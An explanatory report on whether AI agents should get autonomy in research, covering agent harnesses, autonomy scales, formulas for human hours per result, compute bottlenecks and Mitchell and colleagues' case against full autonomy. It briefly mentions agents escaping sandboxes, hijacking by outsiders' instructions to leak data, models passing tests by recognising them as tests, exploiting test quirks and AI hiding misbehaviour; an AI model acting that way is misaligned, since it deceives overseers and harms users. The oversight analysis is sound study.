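# Whether AI agents should be given autonomy, and whether it speeds up research

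## What does it mean to give an AI agent autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or a computing cluster. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent told to find out why a piece of software keeps crashing can read the error logs, change the code, run it again and look at the result before anyone looks at its work. Autonomy is how much an agent may decide and do before a person must direct, approve or check it. The word does not imply free will. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, uses it only for automation without a person in the loop.

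AI companies now use agents in their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system works under human direction on clearly defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Human direction can range from reading every command the system issues to checking its work at the end of the week.

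### How a model becomes an agent

A language model only generates text, so an AI agent also needs software that turns the text into action, in a cycle engineers call the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on which folders the agent may write to. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which then chooses the next step. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message instead of a tool request, and control returns to the user.

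An AI agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and the basic loop doesn't require a person to act between the request and the final message. The model may still stop to ask a question, the user may interrupt, or the software may hold a command until someone approves it.

This surrounding software is usually called the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines it by four functions. It mediates between the model's output and any outside action, maintains state between calls to the model, constrains which actions the model can select, and keeps memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. In research, the harness therefore supplies the tools and permissions, an isolated workspace, a record of the run and the points at which the run must stop. It also manages the agent's memory. Every tool result lengthens the prompt, and a model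 can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set length. An agent on a long task therefore works partly from condensed versions of its earlier steps. Liu warns that this can make a run hard to audit if nobody can inspect how the software condensed the history.

Many AI products use a model without giving it this kind of control. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in code and the model carries out some of them, from agents, in which the model chooses the steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, and much research is like this.

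### Capability, permission and autonomy

People discussing autonomy often conflate three separate properties of an agent. Capability is what the agent can do, which depends on the harness as well as the model. Liu cites a demonstration in which an iterative loop raised the score of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, from 48.1% to 95.1% on a programming test. Permission is what the agent may access, such as particular files, the internet or a company's computing cluster. Autonomy is what the agent may do before a person steps in.

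Codex has separate settings for permission and autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask before acting. Users can combine the two freely. An agent that has read-only access and never has to ask has very little permission but a lot of autonomy, while one that can edit files but must ask before running any unfamiliar command has more permission and less autonomy.

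*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent's tools determine how wide that capacity is. The paper's example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that has only a calculator but does large numbers of sums in the background, unsupervised.

Codex users can have a second AI agent, rather than a person, review approval requests. The reviewing agent rejects critical-risk actions and can approve low-risk ones. The first agent still has to ask, but no person spends time answering. Since autonomy depends on when a person steps in, this setting increases it without changing the sandbox.

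The autonomy an agent has in use can also differ from what its capability would allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that users were giving the models less latitude than they could handle. That is plausible, but turn length is only loose evidence for it. The number of users was growing quickly over the same months, people may have brought harder tasks, and a faster model finishes sooner without being any less autonomous.

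### What people contribute to an agent's work

Human input to research by agents comes in four kinds:

- Specifying the task: stating the question, the limits and what would count as an answer.
- Steering it midway: correcting a mistake, adding missing information or changing direction.
- Approving actions: allowing a proposed step to go ahead.
- Checking the result: deciding whether the finished work holds up.

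The first three show up in records of how people use agents. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code. In 32% of the interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, which is steering. When the agent stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by clarifying a vague request (13%) and getting approval or confirmation (11%). Checking appears less often in such records because people do much of it after the agent has stopped.

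The kinds of human input an agent needs grow at different rates as tasks get longer. A task that takes two hundred commands needs one specification, but it could need two hundred approvals. Much of the practical debate about oversight is therefore about whether a person should approve each step or monitor the agent with the power to interrupt it. An agent that needs approval for each step sits idle when the person is away, while a monitored agent keeps working unless someone stops it. An interruption can also come too late, which matters little if the agent has written a bad paragraph but a great deal if it has deleted a dataset.

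Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests when a task requires dozens of actions. The company's partial remedy is a mode in which the agent presents its whole plan at the start. The user edits and approves the plan once and can still step in while the agent carries it out.

Experienced users seem to shift from approving an agent's actions towards monitoring them. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets the two increases together as a sign that experienced users were still paying attention, but acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction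 anyway, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approval. The data come overwhelmingly from software engineering, where people can test the output, and interruption counts don't measure how many mistakes users let through.

### Five levels, named for the user's role

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. The car industry also has a well-known scale for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels, each named for the role the user still has.

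| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Make the plan and direct or approve every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the agent's work, take over any part and hand it back |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Give feedback and request changes |
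| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a failure, lacks a credential or reaches a consequential action | Approve or reject, and set in advance what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. At the third level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is the consultant, and the AI has a much larger role. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a low level on their scale does not guarantee that a human is involved. Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose full autonomy, use yet another scale.

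Their example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, but the levels apply just as well to a research question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model less deceptive. Someone has to decide what counts as deception, choose or build a test for it, train one copy of the model with the method and one without, test both, and judge whether the difference is real. The agent has the same underlying model, code editor and computing cluster at every level.

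As an operator, the researcher makes all of these decisions and asks the agent for pieces of the work, such as a script to launch the training or a summary of earlier papers. The agent may suggest a test, but the researcher decides which tests to run.

As a collaborator, the researcher plans and divides the work with the agent. The researcher might define deception and write the test questions, while the agent handles the training. Both record their progress in a shared document, and the researcher can take over the training if it goes wrong.

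At the third level, the agent proposes the definition, the test and the training plan, and consults the researcher along the way. It might ask whether a model counts as deceptive if it leaves out an awkward fact, or only if it states a falsehood. The researcher answers, comments on drafts and can ask the agent to rerun an experiment, but may no longer be able to edit the agent's work directly.

When the researcher acts as approver, the agent settles such questions by itself. It consults the researcher only when it cannot get past an obstacle or reaches something on a list the researcher wrote beforehand, such as a training run that would exceed the computing budget. It chooses the test for deception without asking, unless that choice is on the list.

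A researcher who acts as an observer receives a finished paper from the agent. While the agent works, the researcher can read its logs or shut it down, but can't affect the outcome in any other way.

The researcher decides what "deceptive" means at the first level, but by the fifth the agent does, and the value of the result depends heavily on that decision. If the agent picked a test that a model could pass simply by recognising it as a test, the paper might wrongly report a success. The five levels cover only the period while the agent is working, so they leave out the hours an observer would need afterwards to find such a flaw, even though those hours are part of the human work the research requires.

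Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, and illustrate this with an example that holds the model, tools and environment fixed. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weaker one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Products on the market give the claim some support. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed relied on three families of models, yet the AI Agent Index places chat agents at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5, as of the end of 2025.

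Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring it. Feng and colleagues suggest starting an agent on a task alone and then adding human help round by round, first approvals and then advice, until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The help it needed determines its autonomy level, so a better model would get a higher level with no change in design. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score the code that controls an agent for impact and oversight, without running the agent, but Feng and colleagues object that code alone does not capture how an agent and its user interact. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so its autonomy in practice depended partly on when the model stopped to ask. A developer can still cap autonomy well below what a model could handle, and Feng and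 colleagues propose certificates that would record such a cap.

They are wary of the fifth level, where small errors can compound with nobody to correct them, and accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it could be justified in closed environments, where an agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and in work so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse.

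Supporters of greater autonomy argue that agents kept within safe limits would let the same few people oversee far more research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to safely build an automated AI researcher. Opponents argue that risk grows as people give up control, and that people cannot check agents' work as fast as agents produce it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

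## How could autonomy reduce the human work behind each research result?

Autonomous agents could help make up for a shortage of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues make this case in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* for alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to behave as their developers intend. They write that the field has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems is taken from the vaguer, riskier work that most needs human judgement. If agents took over the well-specified problems, researchers could spend that time on the rest.

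Agents are also easier to add than researchers. A new researcher needs years of training, whereas a company with one working agent can start another whenever it has chips available. Wen and colleagues, whose work Anthropic published, ran nine agents in parallel for about $22 per agent-hour, including computing and model fees. They say that thousands of parallel agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

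The copies help only if each one needs little human attention. Someone who reads and approves every command can't follow a hundred agents at once, and hiring enough people to do so would bring back the shortage. The case for using AI in research therefore becomes a case for autonomy. Wen and colleagues report another reason to direct agents less. In their early experiments, workflows that people set in advance often made the agents' results worse.

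They confine their claim to problems whose results a program can score. They expect the human work to shift, rather than disappear, from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can improve against without exploiting quirks in the tests. A researcher would then do most of the work before an agent starts and after it finishes. Whether that takes less time than guiding the agent along the way can partly be calculated.

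### Human hours per good result

Suppose a researcher hands a task to an agent. Specifying the task takes s hours, once. During each attempt the researcher checks in m times, at c hours a time, and then spends v hours checking the finished work. The attempt succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the agent tries again, so a good result takes 1/q attempts on average: two if the chance is one in two, four if it is one in four. The human hours behind each good result are therefore

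human hours = s + (m·c + v) / q

Leverage is the time the task would take a person, divided by these human hours. The formula assumes that each retry has the same chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, and that the researcher never accepts a bad result or rejects a good one.

Suppose a task would take a person eight hours to do and half an hour to specify. An agent succeeds 80% of the time when a researcher checks in six times for 15 minutes each, and 35% of the time when it works alone. The 35% figure is OpenAI's October 2026 estimate of how often its agents completed four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other numbers are illustrative.

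| How the agent works | Human hours if checking takes 1 hour | Leverage | Human hours if checking takes 6 minutes | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, six check-ins | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Alone, no check-ins | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 10.2 |

When checking takes an hour, autonomy makes almost no difference, because the researcher saves an hour and a half of check-ins per attempt but has to read through nearly three attempts to find a good one. When checking takes six minutes, failed attempts take very little of the researcher's time, and the autonomous agent, with the same success rate as before, gives more than three times the leverage of the supervised one. The task would fill an eight-hour day, so leverage equals the number of good results one researcher could get in a day, which is about three with supervision and ten without.

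The point at which autonomy starts to save time follows from setting the two cases side by side. Both include the same s, so it drops out. Working alone takes fewer human hours if

v / q(alone) < (m·c + v) / q(supervised)

and multiplying both sides by q(supervised) and subtracting v gives

v · (q(supervised) / q(alone) − 1) < m·c

The left side is the extra checking caused by a lower success rate, and the right side is the time the researcher no longer spends on check-ins. In the example, 0.8/0.35 − 1 is about 1.29 and m·c is 1.5 hours, so autonomy saves human time when checking takes less than about 1.17 hours, or 70 minutes. If checking takes two hours, the supervised agent needs 4.9 human hours and the unsupervised one needs 6.2. If it takes more than about 2.6 hours, doing the whole task by hand would take the researcher less time than sorting through an unsupervised agent's attempts.

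Better agents raise this limit. OpenAI's estimate for the same band of tasks was 13% in March. With that figure, and all else equal, autonomy would have saved time only if checking took under 17 minutes. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents since then, so better agents may not account for the whole rise from 17 minutes to 70. Check-ins may also help less than the example assumes. If steering doesn't raise the success rate at all, as the trouble with prescribed workflows suggests can happen, the left side of the rule is zero or less and autonomy saves time however long checking takes.

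Researchers can also reduce v by improving the check itself. Suppose someone spends 40 hours building an automatic test that cuts checking from an hour to six minutes. For the agent working alone, each good result then takes about 2.6 fewer human hours, so the test saves more time than it took to build after 16 results. Designing evaluations is therefore a sensible use of freed time if many similar tasks are waiting, but not if the question will come up only once. The time needed to specify the task also limits the savings. In this example it takes the researcher half an hour, which caps the leverage at 16 even for an agent that never fails and needs no checking.

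### When retries don't help

The leverage of 10.2 depends heavily on the assumption that retries are independent. An agent that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, a 35% success rate would mean that the agent always succeeds on 35% of tasks and never on the others. A researcher who knew this would give up after one failure and do the task by hand. With a six-minute check, the unsupervised agent would then take 5.8 human hours per task on average, a leverage of 1.4. If the supervised agent likewise always succeeded on 80% of tasks and never on the others, it would take 3.7 hours, a leverage of 2.2, so supervision would save more human time even though checking is quick.

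Real agents fall between the two cases. They take different routes on different attempts, and the researcher can often learn from a failure what the instructions were missing. A sensible compromise is to let the agent try alone first and supervise it only if it fails. Under the pessimistic assumption, this takes about 3.2 hours, including the tasks the researcher still has to do by hand, which is less than supervising from the start. The advantage disappears when the first check takes an hour.

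The assumption that checks catch every wrong result is no safer. The formula counts a wrong result that passes the check as a success, and a six-minute check is usually more likely to miss an error than an hour's reading, so some of the gain from faster checking may not be real.

Retries also use computing power. If each attempt ran for eight hours at Wen and colleagues' $22 an hour, and retries were independent, a good result would cost about $500 from the unsupervised agent and $220 from the supervised one. With the six-minute check, the extra $280 would save 1.7 hours of the researcher's time, at roughly $165 an hour. A company short of researchers would readily pay that if it had spare chips.

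### Why a project speeds up less than its tasks

Fewer human hours per task don't translate directly into faster research, because agents take over only part of the work. Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel, so the remaining part limits the whole. If p is the share of the work that people delegate and k is the leverage on that share, then

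overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 human hours and agents take over 70 of them at a leverage of 10. Those 70 hours shrink to 7 and the other 30 remain, so the project takes 37 human hours, an overall speed-up of 2.7. The speed-up would be only 3.3 with infinite leverage, and it is 1.7 with the leverage of 2.4 that came from hour-long checks.

Delegating more kinds of work therefore soon matters more than delegating the same work more efficiently. Doubling the leverage from 10 to 20 raises the overall speed-up from 2.7 to 3.0, while extending delegation from 70% to 80% of the work raises it to 3.6. With 70% delegated at a leverage of 10, people who used to spend 30% of their time on the part that agents can't do now spend 81% of it there. OpenAI expects the same shift among its own researchers, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of their effort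 and becoming the important bottlenecks. It also expects that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its measures of coding and experimentation. Proponents see this concentration on judgement as the purpose of delegating. It also makes the overall speed depend increasingly on how fast people can decide things.

Scientists outside the AI companies use AI unevenly too. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists followed up on the AI's output, for example to check or revise it, after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. Liao and colleagues warn that gains on some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential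 tasks remain bottlenecks. Messages to a chatbot are indirect evidence about agents, but the follow-ups suggest that the human time in the formula tends to rise with the difficulty of the work.

Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic because it assumes the mix of work is fixed. When experiments become easy to run, researchers can run twenty instead of thinking hard about which one to run, using more labour in place of judgement, which is scarcer. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes for tasks. Below one they are complements, so a shortage of either limits total output, and above one they are substitutes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research, puts the elasticity between research tasks between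 zero and one, so extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage elsewhere.

The same model accounts for duplicated work. Researchers working in parallel repeat some of what others are doing, so doubling the effort can less than double the rate of progress. Copies of a single AI model seem especially prone to this. Wen and colleagues' agents converged on a few ideas when they chose for themselves, but kept exploring a wider range when each started with a different direction.

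### Computing power as a limit

Agents that write code faster still have to wait for experiments to finish. Much AI research consists of training a model in a new way and seeing whether it improves. A training run that takes two days on the available chips takes two days whether a person or an agent starts it. The agents run on similar chips, so they can compete with their own experiments for capacity. OpenAI describes computing power as another factor limiting progress, and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

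A November 2026 estimate in *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the research group Epoch AI, is that computing capacity grows 2.6 times in a year and capacity for running agents grows 4.6 times. Potential agent labour is therefore growing faster than computing power, so it matters more how far labour can replace compute.

There are good reasons to expect agents to reduce some of the work behind each result. They could design experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones early, test ideas on small models first and make the code more efficient. Sceptics reply that AI research is empirical, so past a certain point someone has to run the experiment, and that each new discovery takes more experiments as the easy ones run out.

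Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out both sides. A software intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any additional hardware. The research note uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, here compute (K) and research labour (L):

pace of progress = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

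The number ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and with compute fixed, there is a limit to how much even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could speed up progress. Forethought was answering an argument from Epoch AI, which pointed out that labour and capital in US manufacturing have an elasticity of about 0.7. If AI research were similar, progress could be at most about six times faster than it is now. Other economic estimates imply limits between 2 and 100 times.

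Manufacturing is very different from AI research, and Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies themselves in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean labour can replace compute quite easily.

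They then tried a second version, in which the scarce input may be experiments close to the size of the largest models rather than computing power as such, because a useful experiment may need to grow as those models grow. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

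The table below uses Forethought's formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, to show how much each answer matters. Compute stays fixed. The column for 2.7 times the labour matches the overall speed-up in the Amdahl example.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 2.7 times the labour | Pace with 10 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu, large experiments) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
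| About 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 1.6 | 2.4 | About 6 |
| About 0.83 (low end of Forethought's likeliest range) | 1.6 | 2.8 | About 30 |
| 1 (high end of that range) | 1.6 | 3.2 | None |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 1.8 | 4.6 | None |

The dispute hardly affects what a company could gain from a leverage of 10 on 70% of its work, unless the elasticity is close to zero. Fixed compute reduces a speed-up of 2.7 to between 1.6 and 1.8. The differences become larger only when agents multiply research labour tenfold or more, which is why Forethought concludes that compute would probably slow a software intelligence explosion only in its late stages.

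The estimate of zero elasticity rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute most companies use for research, so they took a report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Forethought separately objects that an elasticity of zero is hard to reconcile with the past ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply, yet algorithms kept improving at about the same pace.

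The estimate of 2.58 is also questionable, because taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the answer, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input. An intermediate value seems more likely than either result, though the evidence doesn't show which one. Ho and Whitfill wrote in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025) that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. A company could cut one team's compute and measure how far its output fell.

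When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount, EconoTimes reports. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. Together, the answers suggest that losing 30% of the compute would hurt about as much as losing 40% of the staff. Researchers who have reorganised their work around agents may overrate them, but the answers are consistent with both compute and staff mattering and compute being slightly scarcer.

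Faster research could also speed up further research, because better AI systems are better researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating this way. Their model has two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find further algorithms. The strength of each link in a loop is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The model multiplies the strengths along each loop and adds the two results. If the total is above one, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips. If it is below one, each round of improvement brings a smaller proportional gain than the last, and progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

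Cunningham and colleagues express this condition in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. To meet it, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point, based on how much AI engineers say agents help them. So agents could be speeding up research considerably without having set off a self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate has the weaknesses of self-reported gains. They also see ample evidence that the true figure has been rising, but shortages of human labour, compute or data could lower it again.

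### Where the freed hours go

Proponents assume people will spend the saved hours on work that needs judgement, including oversight. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) agree that automating routine tasks could give researchers more time to oversee AI, but add that companies could use that time to advance capabilities instead. This would bring stronger systems sooner, and those systems need more oversight. A company could then save human hours on every result and still have less human attention for each task that needs it.

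Autonomy could speed up capabilities research more than safety research even if nobody changed jobs. Capabilities research often has a benchmark that gives a quick answer, while Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure, partly because AI systems may hide their misbehaviour. If checking takes six minutes in capabilities research and an hour in safety research, an unsupervised agent has a leverage of 10.2 in capabilities and 2.4 in safety. If two equally large teams relied on such agents, the capabilities team would produce about four times as many good results per person as the safety team. The company would have to move people to safety to maintain its previous balance. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, but acknowledges that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

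OpenAI's staff did move in that direction in 2026. Work on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase among the research areas the company tracked. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, to staff moving into safety work and to the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, none of which is time freed by agents. The figures show that a company can redirect effort towards safety when it decides to, but they are not evidence that delegation does so by itself. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how their researchers divide their time, which would show where the saved hours go.

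## Why do some people argue that AI agents should not be given full autonomy?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, made a case against full autonomy that later papers on both sides of the debate cite. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI agents differ in how much of a program's operation the model controls.
2. As the model controls more, people control less.
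3. The more control people cede, the greater the risks to people.
4. An agent that can write and run any code can override the limits people set, and no clear benefit makes up for that.

They conclude that developers should build semi-autonomous agents instead, over which people keep some control.

### A scale of who controls the program

The first two steps rely on a five-level scale. Mitchell and colleagues, all four of whom were based at Hugging Face, adapted it from earlier work there.

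| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which preset path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
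| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

This part of the argument is mostly definition, and it is hard to dispute below the top level. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes writing, running and debugging their own scripts as what sets coding agents apart from agents with a fixed set of tools. By the table, then, ordinary coding products are already fully autonomous. Codex would be at the top of the scale even if it had to consult its user before every action, which Feng and colleagues would count as little autonomy. The table measures what the model can make the program do, while Feng and colleagues' scale measures when a person steps in.

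Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents more narrowly, as systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sandbox doesn't qualify unless it escapes. This definition makes the paper's conclusion much easier to accept but less relevant to research, since an agent could still be allowed to run experiments alone for a week, provided the limits on its workspace held.

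### Does risk rise with the control people cede?

For the third step, Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research papers, industry surveys, product case studies and news articles. They identified 14 values that agents could serve or damage, and judged how greater autonomy would affect each one.

| As autonomy increases | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk increases | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
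| Risk exists at every level because of the underlying model, and increases | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Risks and benefits can both increase | Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance, sustainability |

A simple processor makes factual mistakes that a person can easily check and fix, but a multi-step agent can build one mistake on another until the faults are hard to find, and a fully autonomous agent might act on an entirely invented situation. Privacy risks also increase with the level of autonomy, from strictly limited access to data, through unexpected combinations of data from different tools, to unrestricted access. Another worry is safety, because actions that are harmless separately could combine to cause harm. Trust is also a concern. People can verify everything a simple processor does, but Mitchell and colleagues consider the long chains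 of a multi-step agent impossible to validate. Their claim is too strong, since a test or a proof checker can validate the result of a very long chain.

Some of these claims have better evidence than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies showing that language models give false and inconsistent answers. They also cite work by the US AI Safety Institute on hijacking, in which a malicious outsider's instructions get an agent to leak confidential information. But they use reasoning and examples, not measured rates of harm, to argue that harm increases from one level of autonomy to the next.

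Their security argument depends on the definition of full autonomy. They argue that at the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and so can block it from contacting outsiders, but that an agent that writes its own code could open a breach nobody foresaw. However, a sandbox can cut off an agent's network access whatever code it writes, so the argument applies only to agents without a sandbox or with a faulty one.

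*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of AI incidents in the media, compiled by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then climbed above 600 from February 2023. It is weak evidence about autonomy because it covers AI in general, and the rise began a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, when far more people were using AI and writing about it.

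Mitchell and colleagues support the last step with the history of nuclear false alarms. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The case supports keeping a person between a warning and an irreversible act, and it shows that this person needs a second source of information to check the warning. It is weaker evidence about research agents, because their mistakes rarely have such serious consequences.

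The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to reconcile with the paper's own appendix, which lists complete automation of complex processes and potential breakthroughs on sustainability as benefits of fully autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how large these benefits might be. They recommend that developers adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override agents, and find methods to verify that agents stay within their limits. They also want people to keep some control over artificial general intelligence if anyone builds it.

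Other opponents disagree about whether full autonomy could ever become acceptable. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) criticises an "autonomy-first" mindset among developers but calls full autonomy premature, which implies that it could become acceptable later. Adewumi and colleagues think some of their 12 arguments against it would hold however good AI became. Opponents give four different reasons, and only some of them depend on agents being unreliable.

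### Errors that build up unseen

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of its steps and never recovers from one. A 200-step run then has a 13% chance of containing no serious mistakes (0.99^200). If a reviewer checks only finished runs and the agent starts again after every failure, a correct result takes an average of about 7.5 runs, or 1,490 steps. If the reviewer checks every 50 steps and sends back only the faulty stretch, it takes about 330 steps. The reviewer also has less to read, with an average of 6.6 checks of 50 steps instead of 7.5 checks of 200. This assumes that the reviewer can recognise a mistake partway through, which can be hard in research.

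This objection weakens quickly as agents become more reliable, and fully reliable agents would remove it. An agent that makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 steps completes 82% of 200-step runs without a serious mistake. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps does equally well if it catches and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes by testing its work.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that people make mistakes too. Mitchell and colleagues accept that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people overseeing AI tend to trust it more than they should, and that human bias and error can make compounding failures worse. Adding a person therefore doesn't guarantee fewer errors, but removing the person wouldn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three studies in which agents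 that people could steer performed better than agents working alone. Those studies used older models, so the advantage may have shrunk, and each kind of task needs its own comparison.

A second reply is that a rising risk may still be worth taking. If leaving an agent unsupervised saves three hours per task and raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 5%, it is worthwhile as long as an accident does less harm than losing 75 hours of work (3/0.04). Corrupting a spare copy of a dataset does much less harm than that, while leaking patients' medical records would do much more. This reply succeeds against the objection about errors, because a ruined experiment usually wastes only the time and computing power needed to run it again. Mitchell and colleagues would need to show that the extra risk outweighs the extra benefit in nearly every use, and they can't show that by listing risks that increase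 with autonomy.

### Losing the ability to step in

A person can be nominally in charge of an agent without controlling it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for permission after it has done something irreversible, the person is merely notified. Someone who approves a high-level plan also can't catch an error in one of the commands that carry it out. To keep control, a person needs enough information to anticipate problems, enough time to respond, and a way to stop the agent or undo what it did.

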